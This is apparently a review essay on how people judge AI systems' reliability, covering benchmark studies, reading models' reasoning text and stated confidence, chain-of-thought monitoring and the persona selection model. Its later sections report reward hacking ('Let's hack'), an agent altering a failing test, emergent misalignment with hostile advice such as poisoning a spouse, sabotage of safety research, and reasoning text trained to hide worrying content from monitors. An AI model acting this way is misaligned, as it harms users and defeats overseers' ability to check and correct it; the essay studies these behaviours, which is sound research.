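Dreyfuss and Raux argue that these parents read too much into the strange mistakes. Dewey's measure of similarity differs from a human one, so a strange mistake doesn't necessarily mean that the chatbot is generally bad, and most of its answers were useful. The parents may still have had a sensible reason to be put off, because strange mistakes are harder to predict than those a person would make, so users have less idea of when to be careful.

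*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) tested this idea. The researchers expected that a tool would seem less predictable if it failed at easy tasks rather than hard ones, and that people would therefore bid less to use it. The paper concludes that the pattern of errors may change what people believe about a tool without changing what they will pay for it. In an exploratory analysis, the effect was concentrated among people who rarely read or watch anything about AI. If that finding holds up, people who know more about these systems may rely less on human difficulty when judging them, whereas experience with chatbots made little difference to self-projection.

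### Generalising from one answer to another

School mathematics is a single field, and the ability model assumes that a person judges everything in it by one number. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people generalise across many fields. They asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how a model had answered a different question, and asked again. They use the term "human generalization function" for the rule that connects what a person has seen to what that person then expects. The researchers collected 18,972 examples of it, with questions from 79 tasks ranging from arithmetic to law and moral philosophy.

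For most random pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one did not change people's expectations about the other at all. Seeing it answer a question about a television comedy, for instance, did not change how well they expected it to do arithmetic. The researchers therefore trained a small language model to find pairs that would change people's minds, and used those more often. The small model learned to do this fairly well, so people must generalise in consistent ways.

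Wrong answers changed people's minds more often than right ones. The trained model predicted a 46% chance of a change after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. It also predicted that a wrong answer to a simple question about colours would affect people's expectations about a hard chemistry question, while a correct answer would hardly affect them, which is what the ability model implies. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people think of an AI as having several abilities, some more closely related than others, so that success in mathematics raises expectations for physics but not for literature.

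Generalising in this way can make a more capable model less useful. The following example adds numbers to one from Vafa and colleagues. A user has ten questions on arithmetic, ten on single-variable calculus, and ten on multivariable calculus, which students normally learn last. Model A can do only the arithmetic. Model B can do the arithmetic and the multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable calculus. After a short trial, the user sees that A can do only arithmetic, so she gives it those ten questions and gets ten right answers. She sees B succeed at multivariable calculus and concludes that it can do all of mathematics, so she gives it all thirty questions and gets ten wrong answers.

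Whether she is worse off with B depends on how much harm a mistake would do. B gave her twenty right answers and A gave her ten. The extra right answers are worth B's mistakes if she can easily spot them, but not if she is calculating doses of medicine.

The evidence that this happened with real models is much weaker than the example. The researchers compared eight models by how well people's expectations matched each model's actual answers. GPT-4 did best, scoring 0.569 out of 1, when wrongly trusting a model was no worse than wrongly doubting it. It did worst when mistakes were so serious that a user would need to be 99% sure of an answer, but its score of 0.379 was close to the top score of 0.392, from a far weaker model called Alpaca. At that setting the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt the answers a model gets wrong, so GPT-4's disadvantage amounts to a point or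 two of excess confidence. The expectations were also estimates from the small trained model, based on seeing a single answer.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are obsolete, so GPT-3.5's flat success rate and GPT-4's last place are not evidence about current systems. The findings about people are more likely to still hold. How much harm people's habits of judging AI do now depends on whether the tasks that are hard for AI still differ from those that are hard for people.

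### Whether AI still fails where people succeed

Researchers have called the uneven ability of AI systems a "jagged frontier" since 2023, when Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues studied management consultants working with GPT-4. According to Dreyfuss and Raux's summary of the study, the consultants became less productive when they misjudged whether GPT-4 could do a task.

The frontier has moved a long way since then and is still jagged. By November 2026, AI had helped make computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical question about the equations of fluid flow, but models from more than one company still failed to count how many coffee mugs in a picture had no steam rising from them. The mug question comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark of 544 questions that most people can answer in a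 minute or two, arranged in 136 groups of four close variants. Each of 18 models attempted every question six times. One score is the chance that a single attempt is correct. A stricter one is the chance that 16 attempts, four at each variant in a group, are all correct.

| Model | One attempt correct | All 16 attempts correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
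| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

Some drop is inevitable over 16 attempts, but how the failures were distributed matters more to an overseer. When one of the 12 best models failed anywhere in a group, it usually answered three of the variants correctly every time and made errors only on the other one. In one group about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant but did well on the other three. An overseer who sees a model answer one question correctly would expect it to answer a nearly identical one correctly too. With the best current models she will usually be right, but not often enough for work in which every answer must be correct.

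Kelly and colleagues also had four people attempt each of 315 candidate questions, using only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad. People did best on questions about pictures, with 84% correct, and worst on mathematics and manipulating symbols, with 76%. The models did best on mathematics and symbols, with 98% correct, and worst on pictures, with 83%. Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the easiest categories for people and the hardest for the models.

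The researchers chose their questions to make models fail, so the failures do not show that what is easy for people is generally hard for AI. They kept a candidate question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and only if such a failure would look absurd. The collection shows that such failures exist, but not how common they are in ordinary work.

The selection may have produced part of the negative correlation. Models rarely fail at simple sums, so a sum that a model gets wrong is probably unusually fiddly, and people working without a calculator will make mistakes on it too. A picture that a model gets wrong, however, may be clear to anyone. People would then score lower on mathematics than on pictures partly because of which questions were selected. People's accuracy also varied little between the broad categories, and the human and model scores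 come from overlapping but different sets of questions.

The models' difficulty with pictures is unlikely to be only an artefact, though. Sixteen of the 18 models were released after the researchers had finished collecting questions, and visual perception errors still accounted for about 73% of wrong answers. More reasoning before answering does not fix these errors. When the researchers reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort, its score for answering correctly on all 16 attempts fell by 42 points on mathematics and symbols but only 3 points on pictures.

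### Studies that find partial agreement or none

Most studies that did not choose questions because they defeat models find that how hard a question is for people is related to how hard it is for AI, though some find only a weak relationship. *The Shared Word* (van Noord and Voors, 2026) tested models and people on 200 Dutch word puzzles. Each puzzle gives three clues to different senses of one word, such as *advocaat*, which can mean a lawyer or a drink and is also the surname of a football coach. Three people attempted each puzzle.

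| People who solved the puzzle | GPT-4o (2024) | GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| None of three | 31.8% | 72.5% |
| One | 45.4% | 90.4% |
| Two | 62.6% | 93.4% |
| All three | 78.1% | 95.3% |

Both models did better on puzzles that more people had solved, probably because common words are easier for people and models alike. The success of both was related to how often the answer appeared in Dutch newspapers. But the newer model solved nearly three-quarters of the puzzles that none of the three people had solved. Someone who expected it to fail those puzzles would usually have been wrong, though she could still have used human difficulty to guess which puzzles it was most likely to miss.

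The link was weaker in another word game, the *New York Times* Spelling Bee, in which players make words from seven letters. Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, compared several smaller models with 10,000 players per puzzle. The correlation between what people missed and what the models missed was 0.28 to 0.42. Extreme exceptions included "data", "loll" and "acai", which 83% to 91% of players found but the models missed 94% to 98% of the time. The researchers suspect that the models miss words with unusual spelling patterns, even when the words are common.

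On general knowledge questions, what people find hard only partly matches what models find hard. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), models correctly answered 60% of the beginners' questions in a French trivia game and 48% of the expert ones. Yet five French speakers did better than the models on the six topics the models found hardest, and worse on the six the models found easiest. The researchers picked these topics by the models' own scores, which exaggerates the contrast. They suggest that what matters for a model is how much its training data contained about a topic. Similarly, a Japanese study by Sugiura, Yamada and colleagues, *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025), found that models had particular trouble, compared with people, when the answer had no Wikipedia entry or was a number.

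Reading comprehension shows some of the clearest agreement between what people find hard and what AI systems find hard. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) reports that sentence structures that confuse people also tend to confuse language models, though not necessarily in the same way.

*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) combined 890 results from studies in which language models graded schoolchildren's short written answers. It found no relation between how closely human graders agreed about a question and how well the models graded it, and the models did worst on some questions that people found easiest to grade. But the results covered only ten questions, which is too few to rule out a moderate relation in either direction, and many of the models were old. Human graders may also disagree because the marking rules are vague,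 which is not quite the same as finding the task hard.

### When human difficulty is a usable guide

The results of these studies conflict less than they seem to. The word-puzzle and trivia studies compare harder and easier tasks of the same type, while *Humanity's First Exam* shows its sharpest reversal between types, such as deduction and counting objects in a picture.

Human difficulty is most useful for ranking tasks of the same type, when the same thing makes them hard for people and for the AI. For example, a rare word or an obscure fact is hard for people who have seldom seen it and for models whose training data seldom contained it. An overseer who has time to check only twenty of a hundred trivia answers would do well to start with the questions she thinks an expert would find hard. This works less well as a model approaches perfect scores, because its few remaining errors may come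 from something people hardly notice, such as the spelling of "acai".

Human difficulty is a poor guide to an AI's ability across different types of task, especially between text and pictures. A model's success with a difficult proof is very little evidence that it can read a simple chart. If a model miscounts some mugs in a picture, overseers have good reason not to give it a stocktake from photographs, but little reason to doubt its algebra. For current systems, the ability model goes wrong mainly when overseers use it to apply a judgment about one type of task to another.

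People also cannot tell how good a model is from how hard they find a task. Those who found a Dutch puzzle impossible could not have known from this that GPT-5.6 Sol would probably solve it. Asking a model how hard people would find a task is not a reliable substitute for asking them. Language models are poor judges of what students find hard, and *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) reports that larger models are not reliably better at it.

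Judging a task by how hard people find it is riskiest when an overseer uses that judgment to decide which work needs no checking. The participants who predicted ChatGPT's answers in 2023 were most overconfident about the easiest problems, and an overseer who spends her time checking what looks hard will make the same mistake. This now does little harm on most easy written tasks, because the best models rarely fail them. The mistake is more serious when the task involves looking at something, or when one error in many repetitions would ruin the result.

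## Reading what an AI writes about its own reasoning and confidence

An overseer who cannot tell from a task whether an AI will get it right can look at what the AI writes. Many models produce step-by-step reasoning text before they answer, sometimes pages of it. They can also explain the answer afterwards and describe how sure they are of it.

All this looks like human writing, and readers naturally treat it as they would a person's. If a student writes "wait, that can't be right" while solving a problem, her teacher assumes she noticed a mistake. To follow the rest, he can think the problem through alongside her (simulation) or rely on what he knows about how students work (theory). Either way, he treats the writing as a record of her thoughts.

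### What the reader has to assume

The developers of DeepSeek R1, a model that shows its full reasoning text, reported that it had an "aha moment", as if it had suddenly realised something. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) objects that a person says "aha" because something has changed in her mind, whereas when the model produces the word, it only adds one word to the text the model reads at its next step. This objection goes slightly too far, since something in the model's computation made "aha" likely at that point, though it need not have been anything like a realisation.

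*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) uses an analogy to explain what the text does for the model. Someone has to solve a problem on a whiteboard, but every ten seconds she forgets everything that has happened since she entered the room. Between resets she can read the board and add one word. She would probably write down intermediate results without the calculations behind them, and might use abbreviations that only she understands. A language model is in a similar position because it produces text one small chunk at a time and has only the text so far to work from at each step.

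Reasoning text explains an answer only if it includes everything that affected the answer and the model uses its words in the sense a reader would. The text can be useful to the model without meeting either condition. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with a program that calculates the Catalan numbers, a sequence used in counting problems, by working out each number from all the earlier ones. It writes 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 and then 42. It needs the first five numbers to calculate 42, but a reader can't tell from them how it did so. Another program could add ten to every number it writes and subtract ten before using it. It would write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and a reader who took these as the actual values would be wrong about every one.

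The example shows that useful notes can mislead a reader, but it isn't evidence that language models write such notes. Levy and colleagues accept that models may tend to use words in their ordinary sense because they learn from human writing. If an assistant behaves like a humanlike character, that is another reason to expect its reasoning to be readable.

### Which sentences affect which

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which sentences in a reasoning text influenced later ones. They defined influence by deletion:

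*Sentence c influences sentence t if the model, given the problem and every sentence before t except c, writes something with a different meaning in place of t.*

They left out the sentence just before t, because a model that loses its latest sentence simply writes it again.

The researchers had DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B each solve 15 school arithmetic problems, producing 30 reasoning texts. They deleted earlier sentences one at a time and had the model rewrite a later target sentence, always choosing the most likely continuation so that only the deletion could change the result. Another language model rated the similarity of the old and new sentences on a ten-point scale. The researchers counted 2 or below as a change and 8 or above as no change, and ignored scores in between.

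Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 multiple-choice questions based on the results. Each question showed a reasoning text up to the target sentence and marked four earlier sentences, only one of which changed the target when deleted. As a hint, participants also saw how the replacement sentence began.

In the paper's own illustration, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to work out his weekly total. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The four options are:

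- A: a remark that James is doing sprints
- B: a restatement of the problem, including the 60 metres
- C: "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
- D: a suggestion to start by understanding the components

The answer is C, though many readers would choose B, the only option that mentions 60 metres. Removing B loses no information, because the problem itself gives the length of a sprint. Without C, the model stops listing the facts and writes a sentence that begins "So first, maybe I should find".

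Participants chose correctly 29.0% of the time on average, when guessing would have given 25%. The best participant scored 48%. Participants who had a scientific or technical background or used AI more often did no better, and taking longer over a question did not help.

Agreement among participants was not a good sign of accuracy. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, and that choice was right on 10 of the 25 (40%). The paper's abstract gives 42%, but that cannot be correct for 25 questions, since 11 right answers would make 44%.

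Participants scored 37.8% on texts from DeepSeek-R1 but only 20.9% on those from Qwen3-32B. The Qwen score is below chance, which suggests that participants shared a mistaken idea of what mattered in those texts rather than guessing. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were only about 25 questions per model and everyone answered the same ones. A single question that most people got wrong could lower a model's score by two or three points.

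### What the deletion test leaves open

No reader could reasonably have predicted some of the influences in this test. In a problem about discounted drinking glasses, the model correctly works out a total of $64 and then writes "Wait, is that right?" Readers most often answered that this question depended on the sentence calculating the discounted price, but it depended on the text's opening words, "Okay, let's see." Without them, the model stated the total without stopping to question it. Perhaps the model was almost equally likely to check the total or announce it, so a trivial change could determine which it did. If so, the effect of deleting those words reveals little about how the model solved the problem.

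Deleting one sentence at a time can also miss real influences. If a text gives a price in two sentences, deleting either one can leave the model's answer unchanged. Neither sentence then counts as an influence, although deleting both may change the answer.

The problems were easy and the models solved all 15, so the models may hardly have needed the text. On harder problems, the sentences that record intermediate results might matter more and be easier for readers to pick out. Levy and colleagues expect their finding to hold in other fields, but they tested only arithmetic.

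The test has no human comparison either. Nobody can delete a sentence from a student's notes and restart her thinking from the same point, so it is unclear how well people would do with each other's reasoning. They might do badly, given that the shoppers denied that a garment's position had influenced their choice. Levy and colleagues conclude that the rules these models follow in using language are very different from people's, which is plausible but goes further than their data.

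The result doesn't show whether participants were simulating the model. They would choose B whether they imagined solving the sprint problem themselves and looked for the sentence they would need, or relied on general knowledge of how written arguments fit together.

An overseer can often use a model's reasoning text without knowing which parts influenced its output. She can check a step such as "60% of $5 is $3" whether or not the model used it. If a coding agent writes that it will change a failing test instead of fixing the program, she has good reason to stop it. The 29% result matters more when she wants to know why a model went wrong, because correcting the sentence that seems responsible may not change the answer.

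### Predicting other answers from an explanation

An incomplete explanation may still help someone predict what a model will do next. Researchers call this counterfactual simulatability, although the reader may use either simulation or theory to make the prediction. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) defines it in terms of the mental model a person forms after reading a question and the model's answer and explanation. She uses it to infer how the model would answer a different question, or decides that she can't tell. A good explanation lets her predict answers to questions she has not seen (generality), and her predictions match what the model does (precision).

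People can often predict an answer without any explanation, so a test of explanations also has to measure how well people predict without one. In 2020, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal compared people's predictions before and after they saw explanations. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) followed this design with 28 people and GPT-4. Participants saw a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and predicted its answer to a related question. They then saw GPT-4's explanation and predicted again.

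Participants' accuracy barely rose, from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is about 14 more correct predictions in 700, which could easily be chance. But they became much more confident, with their average rating rising from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some of that increase in confidence may have come from considering the question a second time, since the explanation always came in the second round.

Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the new question. One explanation mentioned a programme that gives eligible American pupils free or cheaper school lunches, and a participant used this to predict GPT-4's answer about whether pupils are guaranteed lunch. Applying a criterion like this looks more like using a small theory of the model than simulating it. But a vivid detail could also mislead participants. After reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with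 people in more dangerous jobs, another participant decided that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger. Participants did worst on follow-up questions that overturned an assumption in the original question, getting only 40% right even with an explanation, which is worse than guessing.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found clearer benefits when language models made the predictions. They asked 18 models to classify cases, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and to explain their answers. Five other models then predicted how each would classify a similar case that differed in at most two details. Because the cases were so similar, the predictors did not need to know much else about the model's beliefs. If a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the bird weighs two grams and the pea weighs one, a predictor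 can't tell from that explanation whether the model thinks a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill.

Mayne and colleagues measured the benefit as a share of the possible improvement:

*gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)*

If predictors are right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, the gain is 6 of a possible 20 percentage points, or 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%, depending on which model gave the explanations. A model's own explanations helped about two to four percentage points more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer. This suggests that a model's explanations contain some information about it that an outsider would not have.

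The benefit ranged from 43% for predicting diabetes to 6% for moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, a car could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that it would avoid active measures because the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Between 5% and 15% of each model's explanations misled all five predictors.

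People may benefit less from these explanations than other models do. In Hong and Roth's study, language models that made the same kind of prediction improved by 15 to 30 percentage points on average when they saw explanations. The comparison with people is rough because the models could decline to guess. The models also agreed with people's predictions only about 60% of the time, so they are a poor substitute for human participants. Explanations seem to contain information about what a model will do, but there is little evidence so far that people can use it.

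### Judging how sure a model is

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next chunk of text, so researchers can measure how strongly it favours an answer. Users normally see only its words. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues compared this measure with people's confidence in the model's answers in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024). They showed 122 people answers from three models, each with the model's usual explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Few participants knew enough to check the answers.

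The researchers then paired right answers with wrong ones and calculated how often the right answer received the higher confidence. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Model and type of question | Score for the model's own confidence | Score for readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

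The models' internal probabilities contained useful information about which answers were right, but most of it did not reach readers. Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. This overestimate is less telling because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. GPT-3.5 got only 55% of its questions right and PaLM 2 got 50%. Someone used to better answers from chatbots would have expected higher accuracy.

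In a second experiment, with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording and length of the explanations. Some began "I am sure", others "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and readers adjusted their confidence accordingly. Longer explanations also made readers more confident in the answers, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People who can explain an answer at length usually know more about it, which may be why readers trusted longer explanations. But a model can write a long, fluent explanation for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one.

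The gap was narrower when the wording matched the model's own confidence. The researchers found this by reanalyzing their existing ratings rather than running a separate experiment. They kept only the ratings where the wording happened to fit, such as "I am not sure" for an answer to which the model gave a low probability. Readers then judged the models' accuracy better and more reliably told right answers from wrong ones. They did not choose better answers to the multiple-choice questions themselves, presumably because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't reveal the right one. An overseer who could look the answer up or ask an expert would benefit more.

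This remedy works only if the model's own confidence is reliable. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that it is still systematically miscalibrated, particularly in agents, which repeatedly have to decide whether to act, check their work or ask for help. If an agent is overconfident and doesn't ask for help, its supervisor sees no expression of doubt. Interfaces that show supervisors information about a model's internal representations might help, because they do not depend on what the model writes.

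### Whether reasoning text helps readers catch mistakes

Reasoning text gives readers more information than a short explanation. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether it helps them catch wrong answers. In the study, 125 people each judged eight DeepSeek R1 answers, half of them wrong, to hard science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Participants had studied these subjects at school, but most could not solve the problems. One group saw only the answers, and the other four also saw some kind of explanation.

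| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| Full reasoning text | 75% | 54% |
| Summary of the reasoning text | 66% | 51% |
| Argument that the answer is right | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw the full reasoning text accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones. This doesn't support the study's conclusion that reasoning text makes people accept answers regardless of whether they are right. Only the one-sided argument increased acceptance of wrong answers, by just four percentage points. People accepted the fewest wrong answers when they saw arguments for and against the answer, which makes sense because these gave them a reason to doubt it. But each percentage comes from about 100 judgments by 25 people, so differences of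 this size could be due to chance.

Participants' ratings of the explanations are more troubling, because they were highest for the explanation least connected to how R1 produced its answer. Participants found the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83% of cases, compared with 57% for the full reasoning text. But a different model had written that argument afterwards, only to defend the answer.

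When people did not find the reasoning text helpful, they accepted 36% of the answers, and their judgments were correct 67% of the time. When they found it helpful, they accepted 87%, and their judgments were correct 56% of the time. Failing to follow a model's reasoning may therefore be a useful warning sign.

Most users never see such text in full. According to Kambhampati and colleagues, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show at most a summary. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) reports that people find summaries easier to understand than R1's raw text. But a summary leaves out some of the text the model had to work with, which might include the passage that would have made a reader suspicious.

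### The dispute over calling it thinking

Kambhampati and colleagues want researchers to stop describing this text as thinking or reasoning. They argue that the description gives people false confidence in a model's answers and encourages researchers to look for meaning that may not be there.

Their main evidence comes from small models that they trained to find paths through mazes. Each training example included a maze, a record of how a standard search algorithm had explored it, and the correct path. Because the algorithm follows fixed rules, the researchers could check whether the steps a model wrote were valid. The models often found a correct path after writing invalid steps. The researchers then trained other models on examples in which the record came from a different maze, so the steps had nothing to do with the problem. These models performed about as well, and sometimes better.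 In another experiment, a model trained on complicated mazes produced extremely long text for an area with no walls, which suggests that text length is a poor measure of effort.

A model trained only on mazes has never learned what English words mean, so it is less likely than a chatbot to use its notes in the ordinary way. But Kambhampati and colleagues found something similar when they trained ordinary language models further on question answering. Models trained on incorrect intermediate steps paired with correct answers did better than those trained on correct steps. These experiments show that training can weaken the link between the intermediate steps and the answer, but they don't show how much it has done so in the models people use.

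The evidence that the word "thinking" does harm is weaker. Kambhampati and colleagues cite Palod's experiment as showing that reasoning text makes people more likely to accept wrong answers, but people accepted them 54% of the time with or without it. The experiment also varied the text people read rather than its label. A direct test would show everyone the same text, labelled as the model's thoughts for some readers and as intermediate output for others.

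Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, defend using the text differently, by having automated monitors search it for signs that a model is about to misbehave. They accept that the text is an incomplete record but give two reasons why it can still be useful. A model can do only a limited number of steps in sequence before it has to write something down, so it must write out at least part of any long enough plan. Models also tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to, and some wrote "Let's hack" before exploiting flaws in their tasks.

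*Beyond Semantics* (2025), which also questions whether a model's written reasoning means what it appears to, replies that depending on this text for safety monitoring is unwise where mistakes could be serious. Korbak and colleagues partly agree, warning that harmless-looking text is not strong evidence of safety because a model may do the harmful part of its reasoning without writing it down. They recommend monitoring as an addition to other safeguards.

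The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Kambhampati and colleagues mainly object to treating sound-looking reasoning as grounds for trusting an answer, and recommend checking the answer itself. Korbak and colleagues mainly want to notice alarming reasoning. An overseer can do both without contradiction, by investigating when the reasoning is alarming and not becoming less careful when it is reassuring. The two sides still disagree about how often a misbehaving model will write something alarming.

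That may depend on how developers train their models. If developers reward text for looking safe, a model may learn to leave out parts that would worry a reader. For this reason, Korbak and colleagues take no position on whether developers should show users the full text, since embarrassing passages would put companies under pressure to clean it up. Rewarding shorter text can also remove information that a monitor needs.

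Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, attribute these problems to ordinary training, which shapes the text to help the model produce a good answer rather than to inform a reader. They added a training stage that rewards text for being informative about what the model does next, and recovered much of the information that earlier training had removed. Such training can make a model's text more informative, but it helps a monitor less as models learn to do more without writing anything down.

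## When reasoning about an AI as if it were a person works

Imagining a person may be the best method available for answering some questions about AI assistants. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026, published through Anthropic) makes the strongest case for this. People go wrong, however, when they read a model's reasoning text as a person's thoughts, or expect a chatbot to give away as much money as they would.

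### The language model and the character

Their account makes two claims. The first is that a language model learns to simulate many characters, or personas, during pre-training, when it learns to predict text. Much of that text is by or about people, and what people say or do next is easier to predict with some model of what they believe and want. In one example, a version of Claude with no training as an assistant completed a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. In Claude's ending, David gives her a lukewarm reference.

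The second claim is that post-training, the later stage that produces an assistant, selects and refines one of these characters. Marks and colleagues call this character the Assistant, and it is the one users mostly interact with.

Marks and colleagues compare the language model to an author and the Assistant to a character in its story. They think it may be a mistake to attribute beliefs and goals to the language model, but that it is sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, much as readers discuss Hamlet's motives.

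An overseer who wants to predict an assistant should therefore ask what the Assistant character would do. This differs from self-projection, because the character's preferences may be quite different from hers. She can imagine being that character (simulation) or reason from what she believes about helpful, knowledgeable people (theory). The account gives no reason to prefer either method, and both are more likely to work if the character is humanlike.

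Marks and colleagues do not claim the idea is original. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) traces it to work by Jacob Andreas and the pseudonymous writer janus in 2022, and by Murray Shanahan and colleagues in 2023, who saw language models as simulators of many characters. The newer account adds the strong claim that post-training picks out a character the model has already learned. If so, researchers should be able to learn a lot about an assistant by studying the model as it was before post-training.

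### Insecure code and hostile answers

Marks and colleagues treat each training example as evidence about the Assistant's character. They ask what sort of person would give the example's answer to its request, and expect training to make the Assistant more like that person. Their best-known evidence comes from an experiment published a year earlier.

Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues at the nonprofit Truthful AI fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. When the researchers then asked the model to rate itself, it gave its code 15 out of 100 for security and itself 40 out of 100 for alignment, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025).

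The second rating made the researchers curious, so they asked the fine-tuned model some ordinary questions. It wrote that AIs should enslave humans, and it advised a user who was fed up with their husband to bake him muffins containing antifreeze. It gave answers like these 20% of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

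A person might have predicted it by thinking about a colleague. If a programmer kept putting security holes in his company's software without telling anyone, his colleagues would suspect sabotage and be wary of his advice on other matters too.

The same reasoning suggests that the effect should disappear when someone asks for the flaws. A teacher who writes a vulnerable program because her students need an example is only being helpful. Betley and colleagues tested this by changing the requests so that users asked for insecure code for educational purposes, while keeping the answers the same. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports that neither the resulting model nor one trained on secure code showed misalignment.

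A small example with invented numbers shows how the account treats training as evidence. Suppose that before the extra training, the Assistant could be conscientious, careless or malicious, with the weights in the first row below. A conscientious assistant puts an unexplained flaw in 0.1% of its programs, a careless one in 10% and a malicious one in 50%. Bayes' rule gives the other two rows:

| Evidence so far | Conscientious | Careless | Malicious |
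|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| One flawed program | 29% | 56% | 15% |
| Two flawed programs | 0.2% | 43% | 57% |

If the user had asked for the flaws, all three would have supplied them, and the weights would not have changed.

Developers can use this deliberately through inoculation prompting, in which they change the requests in the training data so that the user asks for the unwanted behaviour. Anthropic's short summary of the account, *The persona selection model*, describes a case in which training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. When the researchers explicitly asked for the cheating during training, the desire for world domination disappeared. Anthropic compares this to the difference between a child who learns to bully and one who learns to play a bully in a school play.

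The comparison does not fit every result. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes models trained on insecure code under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". They behaved well by default but became hostile again when told "You are evil", much as an actor might return to a role. Instructions that only mentioned writing code, even "You write secure code", could also bring the hostility back, which we would not expect of an actor. The models seem to have linked the behaviour partly to the topic of code, and someone reasoning about character would miss that link.

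### Features shared with fictional characters

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for characters inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity down into many features. Each feature tends to be active on a particular kind of text, so researchers can guess what it represents by reading the passages that activate it most.

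Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They tested the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose average activity had risen most, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misaligned behaviour. The strongest was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Several of the other nine features involved sarcasm.

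A reader could have guessed some of this from the answers, which sound like a villain in a bad film. Models trained on obviously bad advice also gave more satirical or absurd answers than models trained on subtly bad advice. The sarcasm fits what people would infer from the training data, because some of the bad advice was absurd, such as never to see a doctor, and people who say that are usually joking.

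Wang and colleagues selected the features for their effect on behaviour, so finding an effect was expected. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a feature's meaning predicts its effect in smaller models. It compared features chosen for their meaning with features picked at random from those that had changed most. On average, the chosen features produced misaligned answers at most 2% to 5% of the time, and the random ones 0.2% or less. Meaning was therefore a useful guide, although only a fifth of the chosen features produced the effect.

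Marks and colleagues report similar overlaps in ordinary assistants. A feature that was active when Claude Opus 4.5 withheld information it knew was also active on stories about characters who conceal their thoughts. They caution that features inherited from pre-training may be easier for researchers to interpret than features created by post-training, which would make the overlap look larger than it is.

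### What researchers expected beforehand

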